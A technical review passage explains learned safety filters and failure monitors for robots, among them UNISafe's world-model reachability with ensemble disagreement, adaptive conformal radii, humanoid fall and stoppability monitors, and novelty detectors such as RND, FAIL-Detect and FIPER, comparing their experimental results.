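UNISafe uses a world model, which predicts what the robot will sense after a given action. An encoder compresses each camera image into a list of numbers, the latent state z. A dynamics model predicts the next latent state z′ from z and an action. A classifier gives each latent state a margin ℓ(z), which is positive if the state looks safe and negative if it looks like a failure.

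The dynamics model can take its own output as its next input, so it can predict a sequence of states without any new images. Researchers call this imagination. All three parts learn from recorded runs in which every time step is labeled "safe" or "failed".

### Finding the point of no return

The margin only describes the present moment. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is a method from control theory for finding the irrecoverable states mentioned earlier, from which failure is unavoidable. It gives each state the value

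V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max over actions a of V(z′)}.

The maximum picks the best available action, and the minimum keeps the worst margin along the way. If V(z) is negative, the robot will fail whatever it does. Unlike the failure probability F_H, V(z) is a margin and does not depend on the robot's policy.

Suppose a robot is playing Jenga, a game in which players pull blocks out of a tower without toppling it:

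| State of the tower | Margin ℓ | What can happen next | Value V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 1 | Stays steady if the robot waits, tilts if it pulls | 1 |
| Tilting | 0.5 | Collapses whatever the robot does | −1 |
| Collapsed | −1 | Stays collapsed | −1 |

The tilting tower has a positive margin because it is still standing, but its value is −1. The filter checks the value of the state the proposed action would lead to. If that value is at or below a small threshold δ, such as 0.1, a fallback policy takes over and chooses the action with the highest value. Here, the filter blocks the pull while the tower is still steady, and the robot waits.

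The equation has a technical flaw, because any value between −1 and 1 for the steady tower would satisfy it. Seo and colleagues therefore train with a discount γ:

V(z) = (1 − γ)ℓ(z) + γ · min{ℓ(z), max over a of V(z′)}.

This has only one solution, which gives the steady tower a value of 1. The discount also limits how far ahead the filter can detect danger. If every state before an unavoidable collapse has a margin of 1, the value k steps before the collapse is 1 − 2γᵏ. With γ = 0.85, the value is positive five or more steps before the collapse. For the robot arm, Seo and colleagues start training at 0.85 and gradually raise γ to 0.9999, which keeps the value negative up to thousands of steps before the collapse.

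For simple systems with known equations of motion, a computer can solve for V on a grid of states. This is impractical for latent states with hundreds of numbers, so a neural network learns V by reinforcement learning on imagined sequences.

### Unfamiliar predictions as failures

The value function inherits the world model's errors. Seo and colleagues give the example of a simulated car whose training data never showed it entering a danger zone. When the world model generated images of the car driving into the zone, the car jumped to a safe place in the next image. A filter trained on such sequences would classify the zone as safe.

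UNISafe adds an ensemble of five to ten small networks that predict the next latent state. Each outputs a normal distribution with a mean and a variance. The disagreement u is the Jensen-Rényi divergence,

u = H(average of the predicted distributions) − average of H(each distribution),

where H is the Rényi entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. For two networks whose predictions have the same standard deviation σ and means a distance Δ apart, this becomes

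u = −ln[(1 + exp(−Δ²/4σ²))/2].

If the means are 1 cm apart and σ is 1 cm, u is 0.12. If σ is only 0.1 cm, u is 0.69, the maximum for two networks of equal σ. The divergence is therefore less sensitive to a difference between predictions when the networks also predict a lot of random variation. The variance of the means would be the same in both cases.

The new margin is

min{ℓ(z), κ(ε − u)},

where u is the disagreement about the step that led to z, ε is a threshold and κ is a positive constant. The margin is negative if the state looks like a failure or if the disagreement exceeds ε.

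Suppose the Jenga recordings include slight tilts but no collapses. The world model might then predict that a tilting tower straightens itself. This would give the tilting tower a value of 0.5, and the filter would allow the pull. But the networks have no data on what follows a tilt, so their predictions should disagree. If this gives every predicted next state a margin of −1, the value of the tilting tower falls to −1 and the filter blocks the pull.

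The networks' predictions may agree fully on what the pull does. The filter still blocks the pull because it leads to a state in which every next step is unfamiliar. An alarm based only on the present image would stay off until the tower tilted, which would be too late. A novelty test on the predicted states could also fail, because a tower wrongly predicted to stay upright looks familiar.

### Calibrating the threshold

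Seo and colleagues set ε with conformal prediction. For the block-stacking task described below, they took the 95th percentile of the disagreement within each of 100 held-out runs, then set ε to the 96th smallest of these 100 values. In a new run of the same kind, there is at least a 95% chance that the disagreement exceeds ε on no more than 5% of the steps. Like other thresholds set from normal runs, ε limits only false alarms. When they used each run's highest disagreement instead, the threshold was so high that the filter missed many unfamiliar steps.

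In a test with the simulated car, the calibrated filter classified states as safe or unsafe with a balanced accuracy of 94%. Raising ε by 0.3 reduced the accuracy to 71%, and lowering ε by 0.3 reduced it to about 90%. A novelty test that used only the latent state, not the action, reached 77%.

### Simulated cars and blocks

Seo and colleagues compared UNISafe with LatentSafe, a filter that uses the same kind of world model but counts only known failures. In one test, the car had to avoid a round obstacle. The training data contained 1,000 expert drives that stayed well clear of it and a varying number of random drives, some of which hit it. With no random drives, LatentSafe's balanced accuracy was 50%, no better than guessing, while UNISafe's was 84%. With 500 random drives, both reached 97%, so counting unfamiliar predictions as failures no longer helped.

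The car test also shows a drawback of treating everything unfamiliar as dangerous. Leaving the mapped area was safe but unfamiliar, so the filter would have penalized a successful escape. The researchers prevented this by using the car's true position to switch off the penalty outside the map. A real robot in an unfamiliar place may not have access to its true position.

In the main simulated test, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. The arm used either a policy trained with DreamerV3, a reinforcement-learning method based on a world model, or a diffusion policy that imitated 200 safe demonstrations. A harder version varied the blocks' size, weight and friction. The table gives the share of runs that failed, with the share that ran out of time in brackets:

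| Policy and blocks | No filter | LatentSafe | UNISafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3, standard | 41% (1%) | 30% (1%) | 20% (8%) |
| Diffusion, standard | 44% (4%) | 51% (7%) | 15% (28%) |
| DreamerV3, varied | 52% (0%) | 49% (0%) | 22% (14%) |
| Diffusion, varied | 58% (25%) | 62% (20%) | 31% (31%) |

UNISafe had the fewest failures in all four tests, and its success rate was higher than without a filter. But many of the prevented failures became unfinished tasks. For the diffusion policy with standard blocks, UNISafe reduced failures by 29 percentage points but raised successes by only 5. LatentSafe made the diffusion policy fail more often than with no filter, probably because its fallback chose unfamiliar actions that it misclassified as safe.

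With standard blocks, UNISafe replaced 38% of the DreamerV3 policy's actions. It replaced 51% when the researchers measured disagreement by the variance of the networks' means. With this measure, failures fell slightly further, to 18%, but 28% of the runs were unfinished. Separating chance from lack of data therefore mainly reduced unnecessary interventions.

Two filters with pessimistic training, one based on conservative Q-learning, did worse, with the arm failing in 33% and 41% of runs. Seo and colleagues explain that a pessimistic loss shifts all the values, so zero no longer separates safe states from unsafe ones. They had to use calibration data to choose a new threshold.

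Subtracting disagreement from a policy's reward didn't work well either. A policy trained this way failed in 63% of runs with standard blocks and 95% with varied ones. Adding UNISafe reduced these rates to 26% and 36%. A high reward can outweigh the penalty, but the filter blocks an action regardless of its reward.

### A real Jenga tower and unfamiliar images

For the real Jenga test, Seo and colleagues recorded 720 runs on a Franka arm, 90 of which failed. They then replayed the actions from 50 failed runs and let a filter intervene. The tower still collapsed in 8% of the replays with UNISafe and 82% with LatentSafe. This is strong evidence that the added caution prevented failures. The test doesn't measure false alarms, because all the replayed runs had originally failed.

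The filter assumes that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state. If the camera images are too unlike the training data, the fallback policy is also unreliable and may choose random or overconfident actions that make the situation worse. Seo and colleagues therefore added a rule that stops the robot if the networks also disagree about the result of the fallback action.

When the target block changed colour, disagreement stayed below the threshold and the filter kept working. When the scene changed more drastically, disagreement exceeded the threshold even for the fallback action, and the robot stopped. The tests covered a few scenes and did not measure an error rate. Stopping is also safer for a fixed arm than for a robot in the middle of a step.

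### Agreement on a wrong prediction

The filter depends on the networks disagreeing wherever the world model is wrong. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do, using the type of world model in UNISafe. They generated imagined 50-step sequences from unfamiliar states in four simulated control tasks. Disagreement was high at first but soon fell to its normal level, even as the predicted body positions moved further from the true ones. The imagined states had drifted back to familiar regions, where the networks agree.

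This may be less harmful to UNISafe than it seems, because V depends on the worst moment of a sequence. A single step above the threshold gives the sequence a negative value, even if the networks agree at every later step. The filter would still miss errors that build up over many steps if no single step crosses the threshold. The imagined sequences may also contain too few unfamiliar states for the value function to learn from.

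In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) found a more direct failure. They trained a world model on a simulated car, then added a slippery zone in which the car moved 1.5 times as fast. UNISafe's disagreement score barely changed when the car entered the zone and stayed below the threshold until the car hit an obstacle. This is a concept shift, like the earlier ice example. The images and steering commands were familiar, so the networks still made similar predictions, even though those predictions were now wrong.

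### Widening the prediction after an error

Cao and Bansal instead measure the world model's error while the robot is operating. At each step, they compute

e = ‖z − ẑ‖,

the distance between the latent state ẑ that the model predicted and the state z that the encoder infers from the new image. The filter then considers every latent state within a radius q of the next prediction and uses the lowest value V among them.

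Suppose the predicted next state has a value of 0.5, the alarm threshold is 0.15, and the value falls by 0.4 per unit of distance in the worst direction. With a radius of 0.5, the lowest value is 0.3 and the robot continues. With a radius of 1, the lowest value is 0.1 and the fallback takes over. Far from any hazard, the value might fall by only 0.05 per unit, so even a radius of 2 would leave it at 0.4. Unlike the prediction-error alarms on the quadruped and the humanoid, which respond to any large error, this filter responds only if the error could put the robot in danger.

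Adaptive conformal inference sets the radius. Unlike ordinary conformal prediction, it changes its target after every step:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − missₜ),

where missₜ is 1 if the latest error exceeded the radius and 0 if not. The next radius is the (1 − αₜ₊₁) quantile of past errors. With Cao and Bansal's settings, α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, each miss lowers αₜ by 0.04 and each step without a miss raises it by 0.01. Three misses in a row would move the radius from the 80th to the 92nd percentile of past errors. The new, larger errors also join the list and push the radius up further.

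Over T steps, the share of misses differs from α by at most

(max(α, 1 − α) + λ)/(Tλ),

which is 17/T with these settings. This holds even if the conditions change, but it takes time to become useful. After 100 steps, the limit on misses is still 37%.

Cao and Bansal also cap the radius, because a very large one would include latent states that don't correspond to anything real. They calibrate the cap on recorded runs, so the guarantee again requires new runs to resemble old ones. With the settings for their real robot, there is at least a 75% probability that the error exceeds the radius in no more than 56% of the steps in a ten-second run. This guarantee is weak, and it limits how often predictions miss rather than how often the robot fails.

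### Comparing the two filters

In the slippery car test, the prediction error rose as soon as the car entered the zone, and the filter steered it away from the obstacle in time. The car crashed when it used LatentSafe, UNISafe or ACoFi, another adaptive filter. ACoFi, from *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026), raises its alarm threshold when the safety value turns out lower than predicted. It did not react at first because its value function, trained on the wrong world model, rated the car's path as increasingly safe.

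In a second simulation, a robot arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. Cao and Bansal's filter had the fewest failures under normal conditions. When they disturbed the world model by changing the length of its time steps or delaying its images, UNISafe had the fewest failures, but it often classified the situation as unfamiliar and stalled. Cao and Bansal's filter had the highest success rate and far fewer failures than LatentSafe or ACoFi. Once the arm moved back from the vase, the value rose and the original policy could continue. Some runs remained unfinished, partly because that policy had not learned to resume after an intervention.

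The task for a real Franka arm was to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. Cao and Bansal replayed 20 failed and 20 successful runs in each of three conditions with each of four filters, for 480 runs. Under familiar conditions, all the filters rescued many of the failed runs. When the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the dustpan, UNISafe and the new filter still rescued many, while the other two mostly did not. When the images arrived ten steps late (about two-thirds of a second), the best of the older filters rescued half as many runs as the new one.

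These results fit what each filter measures. The jerk was an unfamiliar action, so the predictions of UNISafe's networks disagreed. The delayed images looked normal, so the predictions agreed even though they were wrong. The replays also make UNISafe look better, because the actions are fixed and the robot can't stall as it did in the simulation.

Like the earlier prediction-error alarms, Cao and Bansal's filter reacts only after a wrong prediction, whereas UNISafe can block an unfamiliar action before the robot takes it. This matters if the first mistake is irreversible. But Cao and Bansal's filter starts with its radius at the cap, so it is most cautious when it has little data. It needs about 40 milliseconds per step, compared with 17 for UNISafe, but this is fast enough for an arm that makes 15 decisions per second.

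### Dangers that the latent state leaves out

Like the nearest-neighbour alarms, both filters treat a safe and an unsafe situation alike if their representation doesn't distinguish the two. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) measures how many false alarms this causes. It groups similar latent states and actions into cells and calculates the share of safe actions whose cell also contains an unsafe one. If that share is 30%, a filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse at least 30% of the safe actions in the data to block all the unsafe ones.

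They compared three designs on a simulated navigation task. A separate encoder trained only on safety labels had the lowest share. At the same calibrated miss rate, the filter with this encoder rejected the fewest safe actions and let the robot reach the most goals.

A danger that the cameras don't show is harder to deal with. *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You* (2025) reports that a filter can then learn to keep a failure out of view instead of preventing it. The paper proposes using additional sensors during training, so that the latent state captures more of what matters for safety. The robot then needs only its usual sensors in operation. In one test, a real Franka arm had to keep a pot of wax from overheating.

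## A humanoid fall monitor that explores before it turns cautious

Counting unfamiliar predictions as failures made UNISafe safer but left many tasks unfinished. Feng and colleagues try to reduce this side effect for a humanoid by first collecting data in as many unfamiliar situations as the robot can reach. They then count only the states that are still unfamiliar as failures. On a simulated Unitree G1, exploration greatly reduced false alarms, and the robot fell less often with the monitor than without it. The experiments don't show how much the remaining caution contributed to the reduction in falls.

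### Whether the robot can still regain its balance

The monitor estimates whether a separate balancing policy could still bring the robot to a standstill. This depends on the robot's state and the balancing policy, but not on the policy that put the robot in that state. Engineers can therefore use the same monitor with different walking controllers.

The recoverability value of a state x is

V(x) = E[the lowest g reached within the next 3 seconds under the balancing policy].

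The score g combines the robot's speed, joint speeds and torso height. It lies between −1 and 1 and is zero or below when the robot is upright and almost still. The expectation E averages over random variation in the simulator, such as friction, body mass and sensor noise. A low V is good, unlike in UNISafe, where a low value means danger.

Suppose the balancing policy recovers from a shove in 80% of simulations, with a lowest score of −0.5, and falls in the other 20%, with a lowest score of 0.9. Then V is 0.8 × (−0.5) + 0.2 × 0.9 = −0.22. The balancing policy takes over when V exceeds −0.2, so this state would not trigger it, despite the 20% chance of a fall.

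Feng and colleagues also train a version in which g is 0 at a standstill and 1 otherwise. V is then the probability that the balancing policy fails, which is easier to interpret.

### Short and long training targets

The network learns V from two kinds of target. A bootstrapped target uses a short piece of a recording and lets the network estimate the rest:

target = min{lowest g in the next m steps, V(state after m steps)}.

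A full-rollout target needs no such estimate. The simulator runs the balancing policy from the same state several times, for the full 3 seconds each time, and averages the lowest score from each run. These targets take a lot of computation, so Feng and colleagues use a few of them alongside many bootstrapped ones.

In theory, bootstrapping makes the monitor too optimistic. Suppose the lowest score in the next m steps is 0.2, and the lowest score after that is equally likely to be −0.6 or 0.8. The correct value is the average of −0.6 and 0.2, which is −0.2. The bootstrapped target first averages −0.6 and 0.8 to get 0.1, then takes the lower of 0.2 and 0.1, which is 0.1.

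In the point-mass task, bootstrapping alone instead made the network too optimistic. The mass had to reach a small circle despite random disturbances, and its controller pushed the wrong way once the mass was too far to one side, much as gravity pulls over a robot that has tilted too far. With bootstrapping alone, 11.5% of the states that the network classified as recoverable were not. Adding full rollouts reduced this to 5.8%. Feng and colleagues attribute the optimism to gaps in the data, where the network extrapolated values that were too low.

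With a weaker data collection method, bootstrapping alone instead rejected 38% of the recoverable states, compared with 9% when full rollouts were added. The theoretical bias therefore does not reliably predict which way a trained network will err.

### Measuring unfamiliarity by copying a network

Random network distillation (RND) is a novelty test that Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, developed to encourage game-playing programs to explore. It starts with a network f whose random weights never change. A second network f̂ learns to copy f on the training data, and the novelty score is

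‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖².

The copying error should be small near the training data and larger elsewhere. Burda and colleagues tested this by training f̂ on images of handwritten zeros mixed with varying numbers of images of another digit. Its error on new images of the other digit was smaller when it had trained on more examples of that digit.

f̂ predicts the output of f, which is always the same for the same input. Randomness in the world therefore doesn't directly raise f̂'s error, though it can for a model that predicts the robot's next sensor readings.

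*On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (Zanger, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that if f and f̂ are infinitely wide networks with K outputs each, half the average squared copying error has the same distribution as the variance of an ensemble of K + 1 networks. For real networks, which are finite, this is only an approximation. The copying error does not depend on whether the training examples ended in failure, so RND measures unfamiliarity rather than danger.

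Feng and colleagues change the method by making the second network copy the learned value V instead of a random network. Far from the data, an ordinary copy could approach the same constant as V and so agree with it. To prevent this, they build the copy as the sum of a trainable network and a fixed random function P.

Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer proposed this idea in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018). They point out that an ensemble trained only on zero rewards may predict zero everywhere, even where it has no data, so they add a different fixed random function to each network. Training compensates for these functions where there is data, but not elsewhere.

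Suppose V is −0.6 in a familiar state and P is 0.3. The trainable part learns to output −0.9, so the copy, which is the sum of P and that output, equals V. In an unfamiliar state, P might be −0.4 while the trainable part still outputs −0.9, which makes the copy −1.3. If V is −0.5 there, the copy differs from V by 0.8. The G1 monitor counts a state as unfamiliar if this difference exceeds 0.2.

The difference can also be small by chance, because the copy has only one output. Zanger and colleagues show that the errors of an infinitely wide RND network are normally distributed around zero. If the same held here, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in some unfamiliar region, the difference would be below 0.2 in about 31% of the states there. With eight independent outputs and the same limit on their root-mean-square error, that share would drop to about 0.4%.

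### Exploring up to the edge of recovery

A simulator could in principle collect data by placing the robot in random states. For a humanoid, many of these states would be physically impossible, such as having a foot inside the floor, and would corrupt the training data. The robot therefore has to reach new states by moving from states it has already recorded.

Feng and colleagues train a second policy, the explorer, to find useful new states. It tries to reach states where the copying error is above a threshold. It must avoid states that the monitor confidently classifies as unrecoverable, where V is high and the copying error is low, because a robot already lying on the floor provides little new information about balance.

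Each round of training has four steps:

1. Train the value network and its copy on the current data.
2. Train the explorer to reach unfamiliar states without passing through hopeless ones.
3. Run the balancing policy from up to five new states per exploration run.
4. Add the results to the data and start again.

The process ends when the explorer finds too few new states or after the planned number of rounds. The explorer plans only a short time ahead, 0.4 seconds for the G1. In a toy test with a simulated car, a much shorter planning horizon limited exploration, while a much longer one led the explorer to a few very unfamiliar states.

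Coverage is the share of recoverable states that the monitor considers both recoverable and familiar. The remaining recoverable states would cause false alarms. Feng and colleagues measured coverage for the point mass and for the car, which moved at a constant speed and could turn only slowly:

| Exploration method | Point mass | Car |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 86% | 27% |
| Random actions with a constant bias in each run | 86% | 41% |
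| Trained explorer | 94% | 66% |

So a monitor that relied on random exploration would have rejected almost three-quarters of the car's recoverable states. RND worked at least as well as an ensemble of three networks and needed less computation.

The car could not reach some recoverable states without first passing through unrecoverable ones. Letting the explorer also move the car sideways raised coverage from 66% to 92%. Coverage therefore depends on which actions the explorer can take, and an engineer has to choose those in advance.

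For the point mass, using more rollouts per full-rollout target also raised coverage, from 49% with one rollout to 83% with ten and 94% with 1,000. A single rollout is a noisy label because the same state can lead to either recovery or failure.

### Familiar and unfamiliar states of the G1

The G1's state has 69 numbers, and an explorer that controlled every joint would have learned too slowly. So Feng and colleagues let the explorer adjust only the six hip-joint commands of a walking policy and push the torso forwards or backwards with up to 50 N. Training took 30 rounds and about six hours.

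They tested the monitor on familiar and OOD states. For the OOD states, they pushed a walking robot with 100 N for one second, then ran the balancing policy 100 times from each resulting state to measure how recoverable it was. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

| Output | States | Precision | Recall | F1 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | Familiar | 0.957 | 0.956 | 0.957 | 0.944 |
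| Value | OOD | 0.944 | 0.893 | 0.918 | 0.815 |
| Failure probability | Familiar | 0.920 | 0.921 | 0.920 | 0.920 |
| Failure probability | OOD | 0.915 | 0.711 | 0.799 | 0.698 |

Here, a positive result means "recoverable", whereas elsewhere it usually means "failure", so low recall means false alarms and low precision means missed dangers. The failure probability did worse on OOD states mainly because it rejected 29% of the recoverable ones.

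Over the 30 rounds, the wider data raised the value's OOD recall from 0.672 to 0.893, so the share of recoverable states it rejected fell from about 33% to 11%. For states after the hardest pushes, recall rose from 0.425 to 0.871. The test states were unlike the initial data, but the explorer may have reached similar ones by the end of training.

The table also shows that treating unfamiliar states as failures means rejecting some recoverable ones. Recall uses only the value, whereas coverage also requires a low copying error. On OOD states, adding this requirement lowered the share of recoverable states accepted from 89.3% to 81.5%. Feng and colleagues don't report how many unrecoverable states were rejected because of it.

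### Falls with and without the monitor

In the next test, a simulated G1 walked with varying commands while the simulator pushed its pelvis, torso or foot. The "healthy" walking policy had normal sensors, while the "degraded" one had very noisy readings and sensor blackouts. Each row of the table covers 4,096 trials, and the strongest pushes lasted up to 0.3 seconds:

| Walking policy | Pushes | Falls without monitor | Falls with monitor | Trials with an alarm |
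|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Healthy | Strongest | 12.2% | 8.9% | 20.2% |
| Degraded | None | 35.0% | 10.6% | 93.3% |
| Degraded | Strongest | 47.8% | 20.8% | 94.8% |

Falls decreased more with the degraded policy, but the monitor triggered in about 94% of that policy's trials. In at least 47% of the trials with the strongest pushes, the monitor raised an alarm even though the robot would not have fallen. With so many alarms, the test is nearly the same as always replacing a bad walking policy with a good balancing policy. Switching at a fixed moment might have prevented nearly as many falls, but Feng and colleagues did not test this.

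The healthy policy is a better test of the monitor, because the monitor triggered in only a fifth of the trials, and never when there were no pushes. Falls dropped from 12.2% to 8.9% of trials, or about 134 fewer falls. According to Feng and colleagues, the monitor predicted every eventual fall, but in about 44% of the trials with an alarm, the robot still fell after switching to the balancing policy.

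The training targets mattered here too. With bootstrapping alone, the monitor triggered too often during normal walking, and an older bootstrapping method triggered on more than 86% of harmless states. No test removed only the uncertainty rule, so the rule's effect on falls is unknown.

The choice of fallback can matter much more than this comparison suggests. In *Continue, Abort, or Fall*, Ju, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the same alarm with different fallbacks on a simulated G1 attempting front flips under random disturbances. Without a fallback, the robot fell in 37.9% of attempts. With a policy that aborts the flip and tries to land on its feet, it fell in 7.4%. With a policy that protects the robot during a fall, it fell in 40.4%, but its head hit the ground in only 2.0% of attempts, compared with 5.0% for the abort policy.

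Feng and colleagues' monitor could also trigger a protective fall when the robot loses its balance. Under the strongest pushes, the torso hit the ground an average of 0.58 seconds after V reached 0.9, a confident prediction of failure. The robot would have that time to fall protectively. The balancing policy takes over earlier, when V reaches −0.2.

The evidence from a real G1 consists of pictures and a video, without failure rates. Feng and colleagues expect a real robot to fall less often than a simulated one, because the simulator varies friction, mass and noise widely. But a real robot and floor could also have an unfavourable combination of these properties. Feng and colleagues also state that the monitor's outputs are uncalibrated.

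### Provoking failures in advance

Engineers can also broaden the data by listing the likely causes of a fall and simulating them. Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this for the G1 in *SafeFall*, using 81,920 simulated runs. Each run included one to three of six problems: noisy sensors, external pushes, slipping, tripping, delays of up to 0.2 seconds, and incorrect assumptions about the robot's physics.

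Meng and colleagues use a small recurrent network to trigger a protective fall rather than prevent one, so it should trigger only when falling is unavoidable. Because that moment is hard to identify, they label the first two-thirds of each failed run as safe and only the last fraction of a second as falling, leaving out the ambiguous part in between.

| Part labelled as falling | False alarms (share of stable states) | Average lead time |
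|---|---|---|
| Last 0.1 s | 0.04% | 0.29 s |
| Last 0.2 s | 0.06% | 0.41 s |
| Last 0.4 s | 0.16% | 0.70 s |
| Last third, nothing left out | 4.1% | 1.22 s |

These false-alarm rates are per prediction. At 50 predictions per second, a rate of 0.06% would mean one false alarm about every 33 seconds if the errors were evenly spread. But the errors may come in clusters, and the researchers saw no false alarms in controlled push tests on a real G1.

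SafeFall has no test for unfamiliar states. When Meng and colleagues switched to a walking controller with a different gait, they had to retrain the predictor, although the protective policy still worked. They also limit the system to flat or nearly flat ground, because falls on stairs and ledges are very different.

Ju and colleagues retrained SafeFall-style predictors on simulated flips, and these detected 79% to 86% of falls, with average lead times of 0.21 to 0.32 seconds. Their own predictor, which estimates whether a particular policy will lead to a fall within the next second, detected 92% with a lead time of 0.42 seconds. Both kinds raised false alarms in fewer than 1% of episodes. Ju and colleagues report that training the predictor on states like those in which the robot would use it affected its decisions more than network design, length of sensor history and choice of sensors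 combined.

A small amount of relevant data can eliminate most of a fall predictor's false alarms. *Standing Tall* (Prabhakaran, Grizzle and Mungai, 2025) studied a predictor for Digit, a 1.6 m two-legged robot. The original predictor was trained only on pushes to the centre of the back while the robot stood still. It raised no false alarms on similar pushes but averaged a 13% false-alarm rate on pushes to the sides. After further training on a few hundred side pushes, the rate across all directions fell from 8% to between 0% and 0.3%.

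The retrained predictor took about 0.17 seconds longer to respond, but its average lead time remained above one second. In simulation, switching to the manufacturer's controller when the original predictor raised an alarm prevented 97% of falls from familiar pushes. Prabhakaran and colleagues ran the original predictor 13 times on a real Digit but could not measure false alarms because the fallback took over after every alarm.

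### When wider data does more than caution

A more cautious monitor can catch failures it would otherwise miss, but it also rejects more safe states. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, measured this trade-off for a monitor that predicts whether a G1 humanoid can make an emergency stop. At one threshold, the monitor correctly classified about 94% of both safe and unsafe states. At their most cautious threshold, it correctly classified 99.4% of the unsafe states but only 62% of the safe ones.

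Relevant data can reduce both kinds of error. Sun and colleagues took more samples where their monitor made large errors. With 7,339 samples from 54 simulated runs, it recognised 87.9% of unsafe states. With evenly spaced sampling, it needed 12,564 samples from the same number of runs to reach 89.2%. With 7,212 evenly spaced samples from only 30 runs, it recognised 78.3%, so part of the improvement came from having more varied runs.

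More varied motions don't necessarily include more useful failures. Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, trained one stopping system on states from walking and running in all directions, and another on states from a policy that imitated recorded human motions. The table gives the share of failed stops that each system's probability estimate wrongly approved, at a threshold that accepted 95% of successful stops:

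| Training states | Tested on walking and running | Tested on imitated motions | Tested on states from a separate motion-capture collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking and running | 5.8% | 27.8% | 13.8% |
| Imitated motions | 48.5% | 24.1% | 21.5% |

The training states made an eightfold difference in the first test, though part of it may come from the stopping policies, because each system learned its own. Long and colleagues suggest that the imitated motions did not cover the ways stopping fails during walking and running.

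The system trained on walking and running had no novelty test. In the main test on 179,650 motion-capture states, the robot still stopped successfully in 96.4% of cases, and the estimator had an AUROC of 0.971 and well-calibrated predicted probabilities. So a predictor can work on unfamiliar states without added caution if the rules it learned still apply.

Long and colleagues also improved the probability estimator by removing the arm joints from its inputs, which reduced the share of failed motion-capture stops that it wrongly approved from 18.4% to 15.3%. Arm positions varied between tasks but were apparently less useful for predicting whether the robot could stop.

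Caution is still useful for states that training can't reach, such as the car's isolated recoverable states, and for states that nobody thought to simulate. It works best after exploration has covered most harmless states, because the alarm then rejects fewer safe states while still catching some dangers missing from the data.

Neither approach works well if the danger doesn't appear in the inputs. Sun and colleagues tested their monitor with a wider range of floor friction than in training, including much higher friction. The monitor recognised 74.7% of unsafe states, down from 88.8%, because the robot's feet gripped the floor during a sudden stop and the robot tipped over. As in the earlier ice example, a novelty test could have classified the readings before the stop as normal. Training on high-friction floors would have raised the predicted risk, but only to an average over all floors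 that produce the same readings.

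## Direct comparisons of failure detectors on robot arms

Researchers have compared failure detectors that measure distance to stored examples with learned detectors on the same robot-arm policies. The distance-based detectors caught almost every failure in some of these tests, but they also raised alarms in many successful runs. Detectors trained on recorded failures usually did better on unfamiliar tasks.

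### Nine scores without failure data

An arm can fail in so many ways that nobody can record them all in advance. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, therefore built FAIL-Detect, a framework that learns only from successes. It reduces the arm's observations or planned actions to a single score and raises an alarm when the score is too high. They compared nine scores, and four of them reappear in later studies:

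- PCA-kmeans is the closest to a memory-based model. It compresses the image features from the demonstrations, groups them into 64 clusters, and measures the distance from a new observation to the nearest cluster centre.
- logpZO estimates how likely an observation is under the training data, using a flow network.
- RND measures how badly one network copies another, as in the humanoid monitor.
- STAC samples 256 plans at every step and measures how much they differ from the plans of the previous step.

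The flow network in logpZO learns to move familiar observations, step by step, until they form a standard normal distribution. If Z is the point where a new observation ends up, the score is

score = ‖Z‖².

For an observation with 100 numbers, familiar inputs should score about 100, with a standard deviation of about 14, so a score of 200 would be very unusual for them. But the flow is a standard network, and its training does not ensure that it moves every unfamiliar observation far from the centre.

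The normal score also changes during a task, for instance when the arm grasps an object. Xu and colleagues therefore use a threshold that varies with time,

threshold at time t = μₜ + hₜ,

where μₜ is the average score of successful runs at that time and hₜ is a margin set by conformal prediction. If the average is 2 at the start and 6 during the grasp, and the margin is 1.5, a score of 5 raises an alarm at the start but not during the grasp.

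In simulation, the arm performed four tasks, each with and without a 10 cm camera shift during the run. With two measures of accuracy, this gave 16 comparisons. The flow score was among the best three in 11 of them, RND in 10, STAC in 9 and PCA-kmeans in 3. STAC usually raised its alarm later than the average end time of successful runs. It also took 1.45 seconds per step, while the flow score took about 0.04.

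PCA-kmeans, the memory-like score, did better on a real two-armed robot that folded a towel and wiped up a spill than it did in simulation. It was among the best three in 7 of 12 comparisons, close behind RND with 8 and the flow score with 9. The real-robot tests used far fewer runs than the simulations, so small differences in rank mean little.

On the real robot, many detectors with thresholds set in familiar conditions marked most runs as failures when the towel started out crumpled or had a new colour, and some flagged almost every successful run. Xu and colleagues point out that these successes were often slow or jerky, so some perhaps deserved an alarm. Calibrating on successful runs from the new conditions helped, but an engineer has no such runs when the robot first encounters those conditions.

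### An alarm that needs two warning signs

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) describes FIPER, a detector meant to reduce false alarms. It raises an alarm only when the robot's observations are highly unfamiliar and the policy's actions are highly uncertain.

FIPER measures unfamiliarity by applying RND to the policy's own image features, which leave out many details that don't affect the policy's actions. RND worked significantly better on these features than on raw images.

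To measure indecision, FIPER samples between 30 and 256 short plans from the policy at each step. It divides the space of hand positions into cells and computes the entropy

E = −Σ p log₂ p,

where p is the share of the sampled positions in each cell. It then adds up the entropies for all the future moments in the plan. Suppose an arm can pass an obstacle on either side. If half of 32 samples fall in one cell on the left and half in one on the right, the entropy is 1 bit. If they spread evenly over 16 cells, it is 4 bits. The variance could be larger in the first case, although the policy has two clear options and either would work.

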